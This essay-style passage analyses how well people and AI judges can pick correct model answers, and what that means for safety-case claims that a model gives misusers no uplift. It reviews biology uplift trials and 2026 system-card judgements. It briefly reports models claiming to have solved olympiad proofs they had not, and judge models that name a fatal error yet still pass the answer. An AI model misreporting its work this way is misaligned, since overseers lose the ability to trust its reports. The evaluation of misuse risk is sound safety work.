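People have little basis for telling a right answer from a wrong one when both read equally well. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to read a model's explanation and estimate the chance that its answer was right. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than people's estimates did, so the probabilities contained information about errors that the explanations did not convey.

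A reader also cannot rely on a model's answer to indicate that it failed. *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) tested models on problems from that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad. Their answers almost always included a claim to have solved the problem, even though many of the proofs contained unjustified steps or dismissed crucial steps as trivial. Human contestants, by contrast, usually know whether they have solved a problem.

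#### Earlier judgements

A test suite treats the hundredth program the same as the first, but a person remembers the 99 before it. They may learn what a typical mistake looks like, or they may come to believe a wrong answer and grade every later answer against it. In the second case, their t for that task would be zero, however good their average rates were.

The evidence is mixed. Without assistance, Jain and colleagues' raters improved from 75.1% to 82.7% with practice. They also completed roughly half as many ratings per hour in the later round, so extra care may account for part of the gain. The *EduPanel* experts tended to keep the ratings they had already given. They revised 21% after seeing a wrong AI output and 17% after seeing a correct one, although they often recognised the wrong outputs as problematic.

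### Borrowing discrimination from a model or a test

A chooser with poor judgement can combine it with another person's judgement or an automated check. If the checks are independent, their ratios t/f multiply in the odds form. The chooser who goes by appearance has a ratio of 2. Adding a test suite with t = 0.9 and f = 0.05 multiplies this by 18, which raises the ceiling from 9.5% to 65% when p = 0.05. Adding a typical judge model on MATH-500 instead, which accepts about half of all wrong answers, would raise the ceiling to only 16%.

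In practice, people rarely combine the two so neatly. They change their own opinion after seeing the judge's, sometimes for the worse, and what they see makes a large difference.

#### Evidence helps more than verdicts

Jain and colleagues built an AI fact-checker that was right on 87.7% of the sentences, well above the human raters' accuracy. On the 280 sentences where it was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of people was right 71.3% of the time. Letting people decide those sentences and the AI decide the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

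They then showed people different parts of the fact-checker's output for the same difficult sentences. People who saw its reasoning and verdict were right 84% to 86% of the time when the fact-checker was right, compared with 71.3% unaided, but they did significantly worse than unaided when it was wrong. People who saw only its search results and quoted evidence were right 79.3% of the time when it was right, and did no worse than unaided when it was wrong. A majority vote of people who had this evidence raised the combined system's accuracy to 91.3%.

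Once the raters had more practice, the evidence no longer helped significantly, and seeing the verdict with its reasoning and confidence made them less accurate than they were alone. Whether help is useful depends on the person's skill at the time, so an old measurement of a person's accuracy with an assistant may now be too high or too low.

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) found much the same with answers extracted from science news articles, where 30% of the answers were wrong. People judged the answers about as accurately with three relevant passages as with the full article, and did so faster. People given a language model's explanations were also fast, but caught fewer errors. The researchers had asked the model to justify the answer it was given, right or wrong, which is a harsh but not unrealistic test of explanations.

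Explanations did better in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which used questions from the LSAT, an American law school entrance exam. Of the kinds of support it compared, explanations led people to agree with correct AI answers most often (89.2%) and to recover from wrong ones most often, though still less than half the time (47.5%). One likely reason for the difference is that readers can check a logical argument by following it, but have to check a claim about what an article says against the article.

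People and models can also correct each other's mistakes. *CANDY* (2025) tested people at four education levels on Chinese news claims, some of them false. On claims from before 2023, people alone scored 58.3% to 73.0%, and the model alone scored 78%. People using the model scored 79.3% to 85.0%, and those who also had web search scored 81.0% to 87.7%. Every group that used the model beat the model alone, so people must have overruled it correctly more often than wrongly.

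#### When the helper shares the person's errors

The combined ceiling rises only if the helper rejects wrong answers that the person would have accepted. A reward model trained on human judgements is a poor candidate because it learns to reproduce those judgements. Checking whether a program passes the two simplest tests also mostly duplicates the person's opinion. Wen and colleagues used this check as a stand-in for human approval, and it correlated with their evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, compared with 0.49 for true correctness.

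The helper and the person can also lack the same knowledge. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) planted one bug in each of a handful of short Python functions. Claude found all five textbook bugs, such as a loop that stops one step early, in every run. When the code broke a convention of its field, such as by applying one flat tax rate where the law uses brackets, AI reviewers caught between 0% and 100% of the bugs depending on the field and the model, though the experiments were tiny. An accountant would spot the flat rate at once, but a programmer who knows no tax law would miss it, and the AI reviewer might well miss it too. A test written by someone who knows the convention would catch the bug for both of them.

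Judge models can accept flawed answers that only an expert would catch. For *LemmaBench* (2026), mathematicians reviewed 44 proofs of research-level results that a judge model had accepted. They confirmed between 67% and 83% of them, depending on the model. A user who can't follow the proofs has no way to tell which ones are flawed.

Sometimes the judge notices the fault and passes the answer anyway. *QEDBENCH* (2026) describes judge models that identify a fatal error in a university-level proof and still award generous partial credit. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), one Claude Haiku configuration accepted 28 wrong code changes and named the defect in 16 of them. The reviewer may have decided that the issue did not require the behaviour in question. A person who reads the review can disagree with that decision, so the review may help them tell right answers from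 wrong ones when the verdict does not, provided they can tell a serious objection from a trivial one.

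## Judging a claim that a model gives misusers no uplift

Industries such as nuclear power and railways use *safety cases*, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) dates their formal introduction to 1965, in the British nuclear industry. A safety case for an AI model may claim that the model is too weak to help anyone cause a given harm. Developers usually support that claim with low test scores, but repeated sampling can make those scores misleading.

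### What an inability argument claims

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) defines an inability argument as a claim that an AI system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even with every restriction removed. Other arguments apply to systems that could cause one, and rely on safeguards, the system's good behaviour or the assessment of a trusted AI adviser.

Testing directly whether a model can help with a weapon would be dangerous, so evaluators use *proxy tasks*. These are safer tasks chosen so that a model that fails them could not carry out the harmful plan either. The argument then needs six claims to hold:

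1. A red team (people who play the part of attackers) has listed the ways in which users or the system itself could cause the harm.
2. A system that fails the proxy tasks could not carry out any of those plans.
3. The model fails the proxy tasks even after extra training on them.
4. That training reliably brings out whatever ability the model has.
5. The model will go on failing for as long as it is in use.
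6. The red team is about as good at finding plans as real attackers would be.

Clymer and colleagues think such tests can give strong evidence today but will not work for very capable systems, which would pass some of the tasks. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) likewise predicts that safety cases will rely mainly on inability arguments at first and on other arguments later.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed template. It comes from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, and breaks down the claim that a model adds no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. It defines "cannot uplift" as being unable to raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice or higher. To test this, the evaluator has to know how well non-experts and apprentices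 do without the model.

When evaluators assess the risk from the most capable attackers, Goemans and colleagues want them to use the best known ways of getting results from a model, including careful prompts, tools, extra training and *scaffolding* (software built around the model). Drawing many answers and checking them is among the simplest kinds of scaffolding, but it is easy to leave out because scoring one attempt per task takes the fewest resources.

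### Why a low score is not enough

One of Clymer and colleagues' illustrative proxy tasks sets the bar at 50% accuracy on a set of questions. Suppose a model answers each question correctly 30% of the time, so it falls well short. A user whose checks accept 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones has a ceiling of 79%. The model fails the test, but this user would pass it. (If the 30% is an average over easy questions and impossible ones, the user gains less.)

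Even a score of zero may be weak evidence that a model gives misusers no uplift. If a model fails 100 independent attempts at a task, its single-sample accuracy could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. At that accuracy, a user who made 100 attempts would have a 95% chance of getting at least one correct answer. To show with the same confidence that this chance is below 5%, the evaluator would need about 5,800 failures in a row.

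Few evaluators can draw that many samples for every task. Clymer and colleagues suggest instead demonstrating a *margin of safety* by testing the model on easier versions of the task. A model that also fails at much easier versions is probably far from success, so its p on the full task is more likely to be negligible than merely small. This approach relies on a judgement about how p changes with difficulty, but it requires far fewer samples.

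### Bounding the uplift

In AI evaluation, uplift usually means the change in a person's performance that comes from access to AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids the word as a main label, partly because it suggests an improvement that the evidence does not always support. As a difference between two success rates, it can be negative:

uplift = success with the model − success by other means

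The second term is the baseline, b. The success formula gives the first term, A, for a person who draws up to n answers and submits the first one they accept. A is never higher than the ceiling, pt/s, or than coverage, 1 − (1 − p)^n. If the person uses the model instead of their other means, their uplift is A − b.

A person may also use both. If they try the model first and fall back on other means when it fails, the two routes together succeed with probability at most A + b, and never more than 1. Subtracting b gives

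uplift ≤ the smaller of A and 1 − b

The uplift comes close to this limit when the model succeeds mostly on tasks the person could not otherwise do and the person can tell when it has failed. An evaluator who subtracts the baseline from the ceiling may therefore understate the uplift. Neither calculation covers a person who improves the model's answers or combines parts of them.

The ceiling formula also turns a claim about uplift into a claim about people. Suppose a developer says that users of a certain kind would succeed less than 10% of the time, however often they tried. Success of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, so the claim requires

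t/f < (1/9) × (1 − p)/p

With p = 5%, t/f has to be below 2.1 for the claim to be true, which means that users accept wrong answers almost half as often as correct ones. The limit is 11 with p = 1% and 111 with p = 0.1%. Someone with a fair set of tests has a ratio of 18, so the claim would be false for them at p = 1% and true at p = 0.1%.

### The evaluator's steps

1. Fix the population of users, including their skills, time, money and tools. Goemans and colleagues' categories run from non-technical novices to well-resourced states, and a claim that holds for novices may fail for the others.
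2. Measure coverage at the number of attempts that these users could afford. If coverage is already below the level of concern, the evaluator can stop, because no amount of skill in picking could raise success above it.
3. Assume the best verifier that the users could plausibly have, including any outside test, paid service or second model. Average error rates are the wrong choice here, because an inability argument has to cover the most capable members of the group.
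4. Calculate success at the affordable number of attempts, and the ceiling, separately for each task.
5. Subtract the baseline, measured on people with the same time and the same tests but no model.
6. Report the range of results across plausible verifiers, along with both ways of treating the baseline.

A harmless example is repairing a faulty program. Suppose the model succeeds in 5% of attempts and users can make 50 attempts, so coverage is 92%. The baselines in the table are invented. They rise with the quality of the tests because a person can also use the tests on their own repairs.

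| User | Baseline | Success with the model alone | Uplift if the model replaces other means | Most the model could add to other means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur who goes by appearance | 4% | 9.5% | 5.5 points | 9.5 points |
| Amateur with fair tests | 8% | 48.3% | 40.3 points | 48.3 points |
| Amateur with a decisive test | 10% | 88.6% | 78.6 points | 88.6 points |
| Professional with a decisive test | 70% | 88.6% | 18.6 points | 30 points |

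The amateur with a decisive test gains most, because they can recognise a working repair but could rarely produce one alone. The professional recognises one just as well but needs less help producing it. Testing only complete beginners and experts could therefore miss the people the model helps most.

Even a small uplift can matter when many people try. If a model raises each person's chance of success by a tenth of a percentage point and 10,000 people attempt the task, about ten more succeed. The template by Goemans and colleagues deals mainly with skill, so they list more frequent or larger attacks as a question for further work.

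### Tasks with checks along the way

Many real tasks have several stages, and a person can often check one stage before starting the next. In an abstract example, a task has five stages, the model gets each one right 20% of the time, independently of the others, and one wrong stage ruins the whole task.

If nothing can be checked until the end, all five stages have to come out right in the same attempt, which happens once in 5^5 = 3,125 attempts on average. If a perfect verifier checks each stage, the user needs five samples on average to get each stage right before moving to the next, or about 25 samples for the whole task.

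Imperfect checks come close to this. Suppose the verifier accepts 90% of correct stages and 2.5% of wrong ones. It accepts one sample in five on average, so one pass through the task again takes about 25 samples. Its precision is 90%, so all five accepted stages are right with probability 0.9^5, or 59%. If the user can also check the final result perfectly, they can start again after a failure, and the average rises to only 42 samples.

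| Check at each stage | Chance that one pass succeeds | Samples per pass | Average samples to succeed, with a perfect check at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03% | 5 | 15,625 |
| By appearance (t = 0.7, f = 0.35) | 0.4% | 12 | 2,900 |
| 90% precision (t = 0.9, f = 0.025) | 59% | 25 | 42 |
| Perfect | 100% | 25 | 25 |

The first row counts five samples for each of the 3,125 attempts. Even checks by appearance cut the work by four fifths, but they help little if someone cannot check the final result.

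An evaluator who scores only complete attempts at such a task would probably see no success in 1,000 tries. That result is accurate only for users who cannot check anything until the end, and it badly understates what other users could achieve. It is better to score each stage separately, giving the model correct results from the earlier stages, and to find out which stages the intended users could check. Stages may also differ in the time and other resources they require. If one stage takes a month, five samples of it take five months, however good the check is.

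### Whether poor judgement keeps uplift small

Some people defend a claim of low uplift by arguing that misusers could not tell a good answer from a bad one. This argument has some merit, because people who don't know enough to do a task often don't know enough to judge the result. The error rates measured for people without expertise or good tests also give low ceilings when p is low.

A decisive test is of limited use if each trial uses up scarce money or materials. With p = 5% and enough resources for three trials, someone who picks answers to try at random succeeds 14% of the time. Screening the answers by appearance first, which raises the precision to 9.5%, increases this to 26%. Both figures are far below the 98% ceiling for someone who can run a decisive test without limit.

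However, the argument fails if users have an easy way to check answers. Checking an answer can be much easier than producing one, and users may be able to find out whether an answer works with a published test, a measuring instrument or a paid service. An evaluator whose argument relies on users' poor judgement therefore has to show that they have no access to such a check, which is harder than showing that they lack expertise.

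The argument also weakens as models improve. Even if the person who goes by appearance (t/f = 2) never gets better at judging, their ceiling rises with p, from 9.5% when p = 5% to 33% at 20%, 67% at 50% and 89% at 80%. A stronger model's subtler mistakes may lower t/f, but even at a ratio of 1 the ceiling is p. In the five-stage task with no checks, raising p from 20% to 30% cuts the average number of attempts from 3,125 to about 410.

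Finally, people do more than pick among answers. They can repair one that is nearly right, paste an error message back into the conversation, or combine the correct parts of several. Later attempts then depend on earlier ones and p can rise from one attempt to the next, so the ceiling formula no longer gives an upper limit. Combining correct parts resembles the five-stage task with checks, where the saving was very large. A person may also spoil a correct answer by editing it.

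I would accept users' poor judgement as a reason for low uplift only if the claim is about a specific model and group of users, the measured p is low, and there is evidence that outside checks are unavailable or impractical. I would no longer accept this reason once a stronger model appears.

### What uplift trials have found

A randomised trial measures uplift directly by giving some people the model and others only their usual means. The result includes the effects of participants editing, asking follow-up questions and giving up, but it does not usually show which of these made the difference.

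#### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt a series of biology tasks as many times as they could. They randomly gave 77 participants access to language models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet alone. The assessors did not know which group had produced the work.

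The main measure was whether participants completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) did. The measured uplift was −1.4 percentage points, but with so few successes, a rough 95% interval runs from −9 to +6. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

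In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models multiply the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a planned one. The group with models also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Measuring only complete success would have missed this progress, as in the five-stage example.

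The trial compares access with no access, so it does not separate picking from other kinds of help. People may have failed because the models never gave them a correct answer, because they did not recognise one, or because they could not carry it out by hand. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may lack the knowledge to notice wrong or incomplete responses, but they did not measure this. To isolate picking, a trial could give every group the same stored answers and vary only the checks available.

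In 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND found some further evidence when they reread the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. One task included a planning step that required no manual skill. By the original count, 56 of the 60 people who requested materials for it chose the right ones. But Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues point out in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that many of them had also requested wrong ones. Only 33 used the right materials in their last attempt, 29 of those also used a workable method, and 12 succeeded.

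The original count resembles coverage, since it measures whether the right choice was among those requested. The new count is closer to success after selection, and it is much lower. Under the original count, 21% of the people who seemed to have the right plan succeeded, which suggests that most of the difficulty lay in the manual work. But 41% of those who really had a workable plan succeeded, so the manual work may explain fewer of the failures than the original count suggested.

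Wrong advice from the models accounts for part of the gap, so the gap is not a clean measure of people's judgement either. The trial used models from mid-2025. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes and handle poorly written questions better, and they expect that a new trial could find more uplift.

The size of the effect would matter for policy. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. The 2025 interval excludes a fivefold effect on a typical task for the models of that time, but not for newer ones.

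#### Novices at a computer

Uplift was much larger on tasks that people could do entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave 57 novices difficult biology questions and programming tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to several 2025 models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, which is about three and a half times as high. The paper's figure of 4.16 times more accurate is a ratio of odds.

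Novices with access to models often did worse than the models alone. On two of the question sets, the models alone scored 49.2% and 60.5%, while novices who could use them scored 25.3% and 42.2%. A novice who copied a model's answers would have done better, so the novices' scores on these sets are not an upper limit on what novices with models could achieve. On another set, novices with models scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. The difference could be a benefit of working together, but some participants had found questions from this set posted online, so the comparison is weak.

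Of the novices, 83.1% tried to verify what the models told them, with limited success. When participants with models said they were 100% confident, they were right about 45% of the time. Their overall accuracy was 17%, so their odds of being right were about four times as high when they were completely confident. That ratio is better than the 2 for someone who goes by appearance, but far below the 18 for someone with fair tests. The estimate is rough because it mixes easy and hard questions, and people may have been more confident on the easy ones.

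The two trials are compatible because Zhang and colleagues measured answers to questions, while Hong and colleagues measured finished laboratory work, which also depends on manual skill. Zhang's trial was also less controlled, since the available models changed during the study and ten participants answered most of the written questions. Both trials used models that are now more than a year old.

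#### Trials in 2026 system cards

Newer results come mainly from *system cards*, in which developers describe a model and its safety tests. The card for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in 2026, includes a trial in which people wrote plans for a virology task. According to third-party notes on the card, titled *Section 2*, plans written with the new model averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for the older Opus 4.5. No participant produced a complete plan. In a separate trial, experts judged no plan to be both highly uplifted and likely to succeed.

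An average number of failures is hard to convert into a success rate. If failures occurred independently and followed a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events, the chance of a plan with no failures would be about 0.14% at an average of 6.6 and 1.4% at an average of 4.3. Reducing the average by about a third would thus make a flawless plan ten times as likely. Real failures probably cluster, so these figures are not estimates for the trial, but they show why an evaluator should also report the best plans and how many of their faults the participants could have found.

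### Inability claims in 2026 system cards

Some claims in the cards are about what a model can do on its own. Anthropic reports that a version of Claude Opus 5 trained without refusals remained well below the capability needed to run an influence campaign autonomously. This is evidence against one route to harm, but it doesn't show how much the model could help a person who chooses and edits its output. Goemans and colleagues want separate tests for people working with a model and for automated agents, because either could be more capable.

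Other claims are about the people who might misuse a model. In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic considers the uplift limited for actors who otherwise lack the ability to develop chemical or biological weapons, but says this judgement is uncertain. In the card for the more capable Mythos 5, a copy of which is posted as *claude fable 5*, Anthropic treats the model as capable of significant help with known kinds of weapon, so it can no longer argue that the model is unable to help with those. It judges that the model does not cross the threshold for novel weapons, but calls this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also states that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly uplift well-resourced actors. Such actors are likely to have experts and good tests, so poor judgement would be a weak reason to expect little uplift for them.

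It is unclear how far these judgements allow for repeated attempts. To interpret a low score in a card, a reader needs to know the number of attempts per task, the method of choosing among them and the baseline without the model. Suppose a card reports that a model solved none of 20 representative tasks. If the model had one attempt at each, the reader can conclude with 95% confidence only that its average single-sample accuracy is below 14%. Its coverage at 100 attempts could still be almost complete. If it had 100 attempts at each and a perfect check on every answer, the reader can conclude with the same confidence that its coverage at 100 attempts is below 14%.
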